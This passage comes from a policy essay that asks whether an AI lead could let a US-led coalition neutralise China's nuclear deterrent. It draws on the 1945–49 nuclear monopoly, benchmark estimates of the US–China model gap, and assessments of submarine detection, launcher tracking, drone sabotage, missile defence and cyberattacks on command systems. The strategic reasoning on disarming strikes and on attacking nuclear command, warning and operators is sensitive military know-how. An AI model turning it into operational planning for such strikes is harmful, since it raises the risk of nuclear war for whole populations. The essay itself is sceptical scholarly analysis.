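A defender of the strategy could object that critics have misread calls for a strong conventional defence as calls to override nuclear deterrence. This is right about several of the texts. Nothing that Altman, O'Keefe or Anthropic's May paper proposes requires China to lose its deterrent, and it would be unfair to criticise them for Aschenbrenner's claim.

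Yet many readers infer the premise. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls decisive advantage "a background assumption in a lot of AI policy work" and attributes much of this to Aschenbrenner's influence. Katzke and Futerman say Amodei makes this assumption, and Amadori and colleagues include both him and RAND in the "dominance doctrine" they describe. In a 2024 online discussion, one reader guessed that the plan assumed AGI would let democracies disarm China without killing millions of people. Another replied that the plan's supporters should say clearly what they had in mind instead of leaving others to guess.

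These readers' interpretation has some basis in the texts. Amodei wrote that adversaries would give up competing, and readers looked for something that could make them do so. If the strategy is meant to provide conventional defence, adding a sentence saying that China would keep its nuclear deterrent could remove most of the misunderstanding. It would also make the strategy less ambitious, because a coalition that can only defend itself has to stay ahead for as long as the rivalry continues.

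### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States once had a decisive weapon that its main rival lacked. Until the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, American leaders could threaten the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation.

The United States also offered the Soviet Union incentives to cooperate. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme first, and it refused. In 1947 the Marshall Plan offered money for reconstruction to Eastern as well as Western Europe. Stalin turned it down and made Poland and Czechoslovakia do the same. These offers were close to the bargain Amodei proposes, and the Soviet government rejected them when the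 country was poor, exhausted by war and without nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union did back down in some places:

| Dispute | What the Soviet Union did | How far the bomb explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1946 | Withdrew its troops, after overstaying an agreed deadline | Doubtful. Iran had also promised an oil deal, and there is no record of the ultimatum that Truman later said he had sent |
| Turkey, 1946 | Let its demand for a share in defending the Turkish Straits lapse | Unclear. The United States had also sent warships |
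| Berlin, 1948–49 | Blockaded the western half of the city for almost eleven months, then gave up | Possibly in part. Soviet forces didn't shoot down the airlift, but the airlift itself defeated the blockade |
| Eastern Europe | Tightened its control, including through the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 | The bomb didn't prevent it |
| The Soviet bomb | Continued the programme and tested a weapon in 1949 | The monopoly made the programme more urgent |

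Stalin gave way where he had relatively little at stake, but not on Eastern Europe or on building his own bomb. By the standards of the previous section, the United States contained the Soviet Union but didn't persuade it to stop competing, and came nowhere near dominating it.

One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe, which gave the Soviet Union a fairly good conventional deterrent.

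American leaders were also unwilling to use their advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, citing the historian Marc Trachtenberg, extends the period of American advantage to the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union at first had few practical means of delivering its bombs. The United States therefore had close to a decade in which it could have attacked with much less fear of retaliation than later. Several senior officers argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got further than a strategy exercise. The essay quotes President Eisenhower's objection that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

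Supporters of the entente can answer that superintelligence would remove Eisenhower's objection by making it possible to disarm China with few deaths. That would be a much more usable advantage than fifty bombs. But a China that had just lost its missiles would be in roughly the position of the Soviet Union in 1948, with a large army and a government determined to build nuclear weapons. To stop China from building them, the coalition would need a further threat and the will to carry it out. Override is therefore necessary to end the contest by force, but the American monopoly suggests that it isn't sufficient.

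The four-year American nuclear monopoly is a single case, and a different president might have gained more from it. Stalin also had good reason to resist American pressure, because he expected to have his own bomb soon. Chinese leaders who were only months behind in AI could likewise expect to catch up soon.

### The leads on paper and the leads on record

The texts give quite different lengths for the lead. Aschenbrenner wants a couple of years for complete dominance, though he thinks a few months might be enough if AI improved extremely quickly. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Amodei assumes a three-year lead when he compares Marines with medieval swordsmen.

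In September 2026 Amodei gave no figure for how large the democracies' lead should be. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as wanting to keep it "as large as possible". When she asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. The lead is supposed to give the coalition time for safety work, but without a figure the coalition can always find a reason to extend its lead before it slows down.

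Three organisations have measured the existing lead. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long ago the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, some of them not public, in five fields. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on hacking tasks.

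| Measured by | What they compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models in general capability, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, in hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

Later estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts it at six to seven. The lead is therefore about half the minimum Anthropic wants and just over a quarter of Aschenbrenner's two years.

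Some reports say the lead has nearly vanished. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in April, when the top American model was 2.7% ahead. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a 3% gap in October on LiveBench, a popular set of tests. Both figures are differences in test scores, which can understate a lead when both models score near the top of the scale. In CAISI's results, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test and the American GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on abstract puzzles from a non-public test, they scored 46% and 79%.

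The choice of tests also affects estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI put the lag at eight months. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) in response to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that beat the best American ones at designing the visible parts of websites. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) then jointly assessed the same model and found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

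All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies may use better models internally for months before releasing them, so a government with early access could have a longer lead than the table shows.

### From better models to better weapons

Anthropic expects a government to field a new AI capability within weeks. Its examples are autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating drone swarms. Each puts better software into existing equipment, so a lead in models could become a military lead almost at once. China can do this too, and Anthropic says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

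Hacking is the only one of these examples with a measured gap. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is the shortest in the table, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that its result doesn't apply to other fields, and that open-weight models may not match the large jumps that the best American models made in April 2026. Still, the United States doesn't seem to have an unusually long lead in hacking, where a better model turns into a weapon most quickly.

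New hardware takes longer. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists reasons why intelligence may be slow to produce new weapons. A new weapon may need physical experiments and a lot of energy, the armed forces have to fit it into their existing systems, and it may not work properly in the field. Secrets may also leak in the meantime.

Such delays don't shorten the lead if they are equally long for both sides. If the coalition is *L* months ahead in AI, takes *u* months to turn a new model into a deployed weapon, and China takes *c* months, then its lead in weapons is

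*L* + *c* − *u*

If the coalition's lead in models, *L*, is seven months and both sides take five years to build a weapon, the coalition would field it seven months earlier. But if China needs only four years, China would field it five months earlier. Most military equipment takes much longer than seven months to build, so moderate differences in industrial speed can cancel the lead. Amodei warned in 2025 that China's industrial base might let it pull ahead. However, if American AI cut the coalition's build time to three years while China took four, the coalition's lead would grow to nineteen months.

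The coalition also needs to produce the weapon in sufficient quantity. If producing and placing enough sensors to search the whole ocean takes a year, a seven-month lead may end before the system is complete. China can also respond without building the same weapon, by learning what the coalition is building and finding a way to hide from it.

### Whether the lead will grow

The easiest way to lengthen the lead may be to stop Chinese companies from copying American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this copying. By that estimate, even if the United States ended all of it, which seems very difficult, the lead would only reach the lower end of Anthropic's range. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*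 (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lower figure of up to nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

This dependence on American work also makes the current gap a poor guide to what would happen if the coalition slowed down, as *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out. Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. That would help Amodei's plan to use part of the lead for safety, but it wouldn't produce the longer lead that dominance requires.

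AI that speeds up AI research could have a larger effect. Suppose it makes progress *a* times faster for the coalition and *b* times faster for China, and that China starts to speed up *L* months later. When the coalition has been accelerating for *T* months, its lead is

*L* + *T*(*a*/*b* − 1)

If both sides speed up equally, the lead stays at *L* months, but each month contains more progress. If research goes four times as fast, a six-month lead contains as much progress as two years did before. *On Kimi K3* estimates that the Chinese model is probably six months behind. It says the gap is shorter than before, "but the months are denser now". A lead of the same length can therefore become more valuable militarily, at least where software is enough.

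The lead grows in calendar time only if the coalition speeds up more than China does. If the coalition goes four times as fast and China twice as fast, a six-month lead becomes 18 months after one year. Anthropic expects something like this, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

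But that advantage hasn't yet produced a long lead. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability requires multiplying computing power, so having 16 times as much may put the United States only a few steps ahead. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that today's kind of AI would probably take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, rather than hours or weeks. Several projects could then be accelerating at once, with none far ahead. The 18 months in the example are possible but depend on a difference in acceleration that nobody has yet demonstrated.

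A widening lead might not keep China disarmed either. China could regain a deterrent without matching the coalition's AI, as long as it had enough technology to hide a few dozen missiles or to build a new type that the coalition couldn't intercept. The Soviet Union faced a similar task after 1949, when it had far fewer bombs than the United States. It made an American first strike too dangerous without needing to catch up in numbers, by building bombers and then missiles that could reach American cities.

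## Whether the methods named in the texts could eliminate a nuclear arsenal

Today's AI can't eliminate a large nuclear arsenal, and published studies give little reason to expect that any single method in the texts will do so in the next decade or two. For the entente strategy, it also matters whether a rival would notice a method being developed. A rival would see the coalition deploying sensors across an ocean or interceptors in space, and would probably have years to respond, but it might not notice that the coalition's software had become much better at finding trucks in satellite images or flaws in a command network.

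Aschenbrenner proposed finding submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging weapons with tiny drones, and building far better missile defences. Amodei added cyberattacks on warning satellites and influence operations against the people who run nuclear forces. These methods would together have to stop almost every weapon to give the coalition complete dominance.

### The arithmetic of a complete strike

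As with China's mobile launchers earlier, the chance that none of *N* weapons survives is *p* to the power of *N* if the attacker eliminates each one independently with probability *p*. For 100 weapons:

| Chance of eliminating each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

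At 99% reliability, the attacker has a 37% chance of complete success, but also a 26% chance that two or more weapons survive. The difference between 99% and 99.9% therefore matters a great deal, and the attacker can hardly find out which figure is true. To be 95% confident that a method works at least 99.9% of the time, the attacker would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure.

A flaw shared by all the weapons would greatly help the attacker. If each of 100 launchers independently has a 90% chance of failing to fire, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.003%. If they all depend on the same software, and the attacker has a 90% chance of disabling it, the chance that all 100 fail rises to 90%.

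The possibility that the attacker has missed a group of weapons lowers its chance of eliminating the whole arsenal. Suppose the attacker can eliminate each of 100 known weapons with 99.9% probability, but there is a 20% chance that its sensors have missed a submarine at sea. Its chance of complete success falls from 90% to 72%. Even if it were certain to eliminate all 100 known weapons, its chance would be only 80%.

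Not all strategists think a strike has to destroy the whole arsenal. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. He said most academics who study deterrence think the difference matters little, because even a few nuclear explosions would be unacceptable. Damage limitation might make an American threat somewhat more believable in a crisis, but it doesn't give the coalition the victory without significant casualties that Aschenbrenner promised.

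### The case that arsenals are already less safe than they look

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for two decades that nuclear arsenals are more vulnerable than most people assume. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it could plausibly destroy the entire Russian long-range arsenal. In 2017 they argued more generally that accurate missiles had made silos easier to destroy and that better sensors had made mobile weapons easier to find. Neither argument depends on superintelligence, so counterforce can't be dismissed as science fiction.

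Their work shows that an arsenal's ability to survive depends on what both sides build and can change, but it doesn't show that a president could count on a disarming strike. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale is sympathetic to the idea but still finds several assumptions in the 2006 model optimistic. The same post describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, but only under generous assumptions.

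The post also gives one of the most detailed public arguments that AI could make such a strike possible. It assumes that by the mid-2030s AI will be able to do most office work and programming, without being superintelligent, and will make military hardware much cheaper to design and build. The attacker would strike without warning in peacetime, when most mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. Missile defences would then stop any surviving missiles. The blogger estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare.

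This plan would suit an attack on China better than one on the United States, because China keeps most of its warheads in storage and usually has about one missile submarine on patrol. But the plan depends on complete surprise, even though the attacker must build a huge missile defence that everyone can see. If China responded by dispersing its launchers and sending more submarines to sea, the attacker would face the much harder problem the plan tries to avoid.

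### Finding submarines

A submerged submarine makes some noise, its steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and it may leave a wake that radar satellites can detect. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might combine these faint signals from thousands of sensors, including some on underwater drones, and pick out a pattern that people would miss.

Such a system would not need a clear view of the submarine at any one moment. Finabel (2026), a research centre that works with European armies, describes a method in which a computer simulates many paths a submarine might have taken, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as new signals arrive. Signals from a real submarine continue to fit a plausible path, so the method can distinguish them from random noise, which soon stops fitting any.

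Jason Pruet, Anna Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and Josh Achiam published the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* on 6 February 2026, after interviewing senior national-security officials and other experts. They ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the newest American missile submarines would face technology that their designers had not expected until 50 years after the submarines retired.

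This is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues explicitly avoid predictions. Their paper is still notable because OpenAI staff apply the same tenfold speedup as Aschenbrenner to the weapons he considers vulnerable. They also give a concrete example of how the speedup might threaten those weapons. Superconductors can make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, but they have to be very cold. AI is starting to help researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea. Nobody has yet confirmed a breakthrough.

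Even a breakthrough in sensitivity might not extend the range of magnetic sensors very far. Far from a submarine, its magnetic disturbance weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect it only about ten times as far away. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a more sensitive sensor also picks up more natural variation in the magnetic field.

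False alarms are another problem. Suppose a navy divides a patrol area into 100,000 patches, one of which contains a submarine. A detector that wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 1,000 empty patches will produce about 100 false alarms per scan and at most one correct detection. Software can rule out many of the false alarms by tracking how the detected objects move, but a decoy that moves and sounds like a submarine will pass that test. Finabel adds that passive sonar, which only listens, can't reliably distinguish missile submarines from other submarines.

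Tom Stefanick, a specialist in submarine warfare, thinks that better algorithms can't fully compensate for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), he writes that passive sonar's detection range seems to be shrinking for all submarines, despite improvements in signal processing. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation "over the next 20 years and beyond".

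Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, published in *International Security*. He compares quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar offers a real improvement in detection. He calls that improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

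Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) are more worried. In *Transparent Oceans?*, they warned that the task of keeping submarines hidden from new sensors may become "insuperable". Asia Times reports one forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also reports on Chinese articles claiming that a detection system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, caution that such a system would need many connected sensors and probably a lot of data about its targets. If ten submarines were at sea and each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one survived.

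China's submarines are easier targets than America's. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were relatively noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. China has a similar disadvantage because its submarine bases are close to American allies. Stefanick assumes that submarines in port are visible to satellites, and says American attack submarines could detect Chinese missile submarines as they leave. With only one Chinese missile submarine on patrol, the United States might sometimes be able to follow it without help from AI.

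China compensates by keeping its missile submarines near home, where aircraft, ships, mines and land-based missiles can protect them. Sensors are also much easier to install and maintain there than in distant oceans. Small Wars Journal describes a Chinese network, from the seabed to space, that tracks submarines in the South China Sea. Stefanick expects better sensors to help the defender more than the attacker, because China can use them to find the American submarines that are looking for its own.

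China is also enlarging its submarine force. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, called China's undersea programme arguably the most consequential expansion of its kind since the Cold War. New submarines take years to build, but so would an ocean-wide sensor network. The coalition would have to put some sensors in waters where China could remove or jam them, and it could hardly keep such a project secret.

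### Tracking mobile launchers

AI already does part of this job well. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software can search them for vehicles of a particular size and shape. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train the software on.

Analyzing satellite images quickly matters as much as recognizing launchers in them. Suppose a launcher can move at 40 km an hour. It could be anywhere within 20 km half an hour after a satellite photographs it, an area of about 1,250 square km. If better software cuts the delay to three minutes, the radius falls to 2 km and the area to about 13 square km. This is why Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search or bombard.

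AI might also predict where launchers will go. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". Chinese missile crews probably have habits too, and they can't easily learn which ones a foreign AI system has detected.

The Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show the advantage of a technological lead, is a discouraging precedent for destroying mobile missiles. Iraq fired Scud missiles from trucks, and the coalition sent many aircraft to hunt for them over open desert. A study commissioned by the US Air Force after the war found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. The coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks, but its technological lead was of little use against a few dozen trucks that hid and moved. Sensors have improved a great deal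 since 1991, but China has tunnels, mountains and more advanced air defences than Iraq had.

Hiding a launcher takes less advanced technology than finding one. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys, or move launchers at night and under cloud. If China built three convincing decoys for each of its 132 intercontinental launchers, an attacker that couldn't tell them apart would have to destroy 528 vehicles. In a crisis, China could also attack the satellites that monitor its roads, though this would be provocative. RAND's Edward Geist, whom Lalwani cites, thinks AI could also help the defender by designing better deceptions.

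New satellites would take years to launch, and China would see them. But software that analyses existing data could improve within months. Winter-Levy warns that a rival might not know about such a breakthrough, in which case it would have no particular reason to build more decoys. Of the methods that require finding weapons, better software is therefore the most likely to give the coalition an advantage until China responds. The coalition would still have to deal with submarines and silos.

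### Sabotage by small drones

In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack strategic bombers at several air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. The attack destroyed or damaged a number of nuclear-capable aircraft. This is the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's idea that cheap drones can get past a nuclear power's defences.

The bombers were standing in the open, though, and a small explosive charge can ruin an aircraft's wing or fuel tank. Missiles in silos sit under heavy concrete and steel covers, and many mobile launchers spend their time in tunnels. A mouse-sized drone would carry far less explosive than the Ukrainian drones and have a much smaller battery. Pruet and colleagues list better batteries among the advances that could make uncrewed weapons more capable, but even a drone with the range to cross China would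 need enough explosive to damage its target.

Drones could instead try to jam the missiles' launch equipment, though IAPS doubts that this would stop every missile. The small explosions it considers would block launch mechanisms only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy each missile before its crew repaired the damage. IAPS gives no engineering calculation to support its doubt.

Secrecy is an even bigger problem if the attacker needs millions of drones. If it places a million near Chinese missiles and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being discovered, the chance that China finds none is 37%, by the same arithmetic that makes a complete strike so difficult. One captured drone could reveal the whole plan, and China could then inspect its bases, seal openings and move its launchers.

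Ukraine spent about 18 months preparing an attack with 117 drones on aircraft whose locations it knew. A robot factory might build a million smaller drones much faster, but the attacker would still have to bring them into China and get each one close to a hidden weapon. Drones could plausibly destroy some bombers and exposed launchers at the start of a war.

### Mass missile defence

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel as grounds for hope about missile defence. Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of what Iran fired, but that figure included slow drones and cruise missiles, which are much easier to shoot down than ballistic missiles. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) gives an interception rate of 70 to 80% for the ballistic missiles Iran fired in April and October 2024. In the June 2025 war, Iranian missiles again got through and killed people in Israeli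 cities.

Against ten nuclear warheads, a defence that stops 99% has a 90% chance of stopping them all, while one that stops 75% has about a 6% chance. The Iranian missiles were also crude and medium-range, and the defenders had time to prepare. An intercontinental missile travels at about 15,000 miles an hour, and China can put decoys on it.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines whether the United States could stop even one North Korean ICBM, or ten fired in quick succession. It concludes that American defences against such missiles have little capability and will probably still have little in 15 years. The study excludes Chinese and Russian missiles because they would be even harder to stop. It also doesn't assess what would happen if superintelligence accelerated engineering, so its forecast is evidence about what ordinary engineering progress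 could achieve.

A defence can try to stop an ICBM during any of three phases, each of which has its own problem:

| Phase | How long it lasts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the rocket is burning | 3 to 5 minutes | An interceptor has to be close by already |
| Midcourse, in space | 20 to 30 minutes | Light decoys travel along with the warhead |
| Terminal, back in the atmosphere | Less than a minute | Each city needs interceptors nearby |

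The United States has 44 interceptors for the midcourse phase, each with about a 55% chance of success, according to Pimpale. If it fired four at each warhead and their failures were independent, it would have a 96% chance of stopping each one, but it would have enough interceptors for only 11 warheads. The failures probably wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool all four.

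AI could help missile defence by recognising decoys, predicting trajectories and designing lighter interceptors. But Winter-Levy points out that the software would need good data about enemy decoys, and that a rival could make its missile tests deliberately misleading. Decoys are also usually cheaper to build than interceptors.

Space-based interceptors could attack missiles before they release any decoys. But the interceptors would orbit the Earth, so most of them would be out of range at any given moment. Lamb and Grego cite the American Physical Society's estimate that stopping four liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles would require at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, with one available for each missile. Using all four available interceptors against one missile would improve the odds of stopping it but leave none for the other three. To stop ten solid-fuelled missiles, which are harder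 to intercept because they burn faster, the United States would need about 40,000 interceptors. Building and launching them could cost around $1 trillion.

A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If that applied to interceptors, 40,000 of them would cost about $100 billion, which the United States could afford. The blogger pimpale imagines roughly 100,000 interceptors, which would be enough for 25 missiles fired together at the same ratio of 4,000 interceptors per missile. China has 475 ICBM launchers, so the attacker would first have to eliminate about 95% of them, assuming that all were loaded. The ratio comes from a study of North Korea and might differ for China, but at this ratio the defence could only supplement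 a very successful first strike.

A constellation of 40,000 interceptors would also take time to build. SpaceX, which launches more satellites than anyone else, needed more than six years to put its first 10,000 Starlink satellites into orbit. At that rate, 40,000 interceptors would take about 25 years. At ten times that rate, they would take about two and a half years. An industrial explosion might make a large constellation possible within a few years, but China would be able to count the interceptors as they went up.

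China could respond to a missile defence by building more missiles or by using weapons that bypass it. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a country could also smuggle a bomb across a border. The American Physical Society notes that a missile defence begins to provoke other countries immediately but protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect. The coalition would therefore increase the threat against itself for years before it had a defence it could rely on.

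### Attacks on command, warning and operators

Nuclear weapons cannot be used if nobody can order their launch. Command systems may have shared weaknesses that an attacker could exploit to disable many weapons at once, and AI is quickly getting better at finding software flaws. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and also the hardest to assess. Governments keep the details of these systems secret, so optimists and sceptics both have little public evidence to cite.

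IAPS suggests that countries could thoroughly protect their command systems by disconnecting the most important computers from outside networks, which engineers call an air gap. But air gaps can fail. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a portable drive, and destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium, so even malware that gets into a well-protected nuclear facility may cause only a temporary setback.

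An attacker would have to disable many parts of a nuclear command system at about the same time. The American one includes more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers in other countries are 700 metres underground. Many parts use different software or radio frequencies, and some may hardly use computers. The attacker would also need access to the networks for a long time before the strike, and the defender might discover the intrusion and treat it as the start of a war.

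The malware would be as hard to test as the rest of a disarming strike. The attacker can try it on a copy of the target system, but the copy will only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real system, which is a closely guarded secret. If the malware stops only 90% of the missile crews, the other 10% may launch.

A cyberattack that kept China from launching for several hours might still help, by giving American forces more time to find and destroy mobile launchers. But the delay would be useful only if those forces could destroy the remaining launchers before it ended, so the attacker would still depend on the other methods.

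An attack on warning satellites would do less, because it mainly endangers missiles in silos. It could also make Chinese leaders think an attack had begun. The American satellites that Amodei worries about belong to a system that also includes ground-based radars, so blinding them would shorten the warning but not eliminate it.

Influence operations against operators have the least published support. To disarm a country, they would have to stop every missile crew able to launch, and submarine crews on patrol have little contact with the outside world. Misleading a few leaders may be easier. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that people under stress tend to trust information from a machine over their own judgement. If a country relied on AI to interpret warnings, an attacker that corrupted the system might persuade the country's leaders to wait, but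 might also persuade them to launch.

Some nuclear powers have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for a commander who concludes that Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leadership. China could adopt something similar, but it has traditionally kept its nuclear forces under tight central control, which may make it more vulnerable than Britain or Russia to an attack on its command system.

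Such precautions are themselves dangerous. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which summarises Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, notes that states worried about AI-based attacks may require fewer steps to launch. If China gave more officers the authority to fire, an attacker would find it harder to stop them all, but an accident or misunderstanding would be more likely to start a nuclear war. China could make that change in weeks, well before anyone proved that a cyberattack would work.

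### How much depends on superintelligence

The evidence for each method supports a much smaller claim than nuclear override:

| Method | What has already happened | What override would require |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | The US Navy tracked noisy Soviet submarines, and AI modestly improves sonar | Finding every quiet submarine at the same time |
| Tracking launchers | AI recognises vehicles in large sets of images | Following every launcher despite tunnels and decoys |
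| Small drones | Drones destroyed bombers on open airfields | Disabling missiles in silos, tunnels and submarines |
| Missile defence | Defenders stopped most of Iran's medium-range missiles | Stopping nearly every surviving warhead, including those with decoys |
| Command and operators | Malware crossed an air gap and damaged machines | Silencing all nuclear forces until the attacker had destroyed them |

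Superintelligence might close the gap between the second column and the third, but nobody can measure how likely that is. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote two researchers who think AI might slow science if it makes good predictions from incorrect theories.

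Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that deterrence would survive, don't claim to know what superintelligence could do. Lalwani said that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, "could really change the calculus". Winter-Levy thinks some limits would remain even then, because the laws of physics would still apply and armed forces would need time to test new weapons and learn to use them. He also mentions Geist's argument that some of these search problems may be too hard for any computer. Even the blogger who argues for counterforce expects progress to slow once physical experiments become the bottleneck.

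The outcome may depend less on how intelligent the AI becomes than on which side can act faster. Suppose that the coalition needs *d* months to deploy a new capability, China notices the project after *s* months, and China then needs *r* months to protect its forces. China is vulnerable for

*s* + *r* − *d*

months if the result is positive, and never if it is negative. The following numbers are only illustrations. A missile defence might take 60 months to build, with China noticing after 12 and needing 36 to respond, so China would be ready a year before the defence was. Launcher-tracking software might take three months to deploy, with China noticing after 12 and needing six to respond. China would then be vulnerable for 15 months.

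AI could open the first window by shortening *d*. If robot factories built the missile defence in 24 months instead of 60, China would be vulnerable for two years. This is the strongest argument for taking override seriously, and pimpale relies on it by assuming that the side with better AI can adapt faster. But many of China's responses, such as decoys, tunnels and more submarines on patrol, don't require the best AI. If China were moderately behind in AI, it could still use its own AI and factories to shorten *r* as well.

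The coalition also needs China's different nuclear forces to be vulnerable at the same time. If it could track every mobile launcher from 2031 until China adapted in 2032, but could not find China's submarines until 2035, it could never safely attack.
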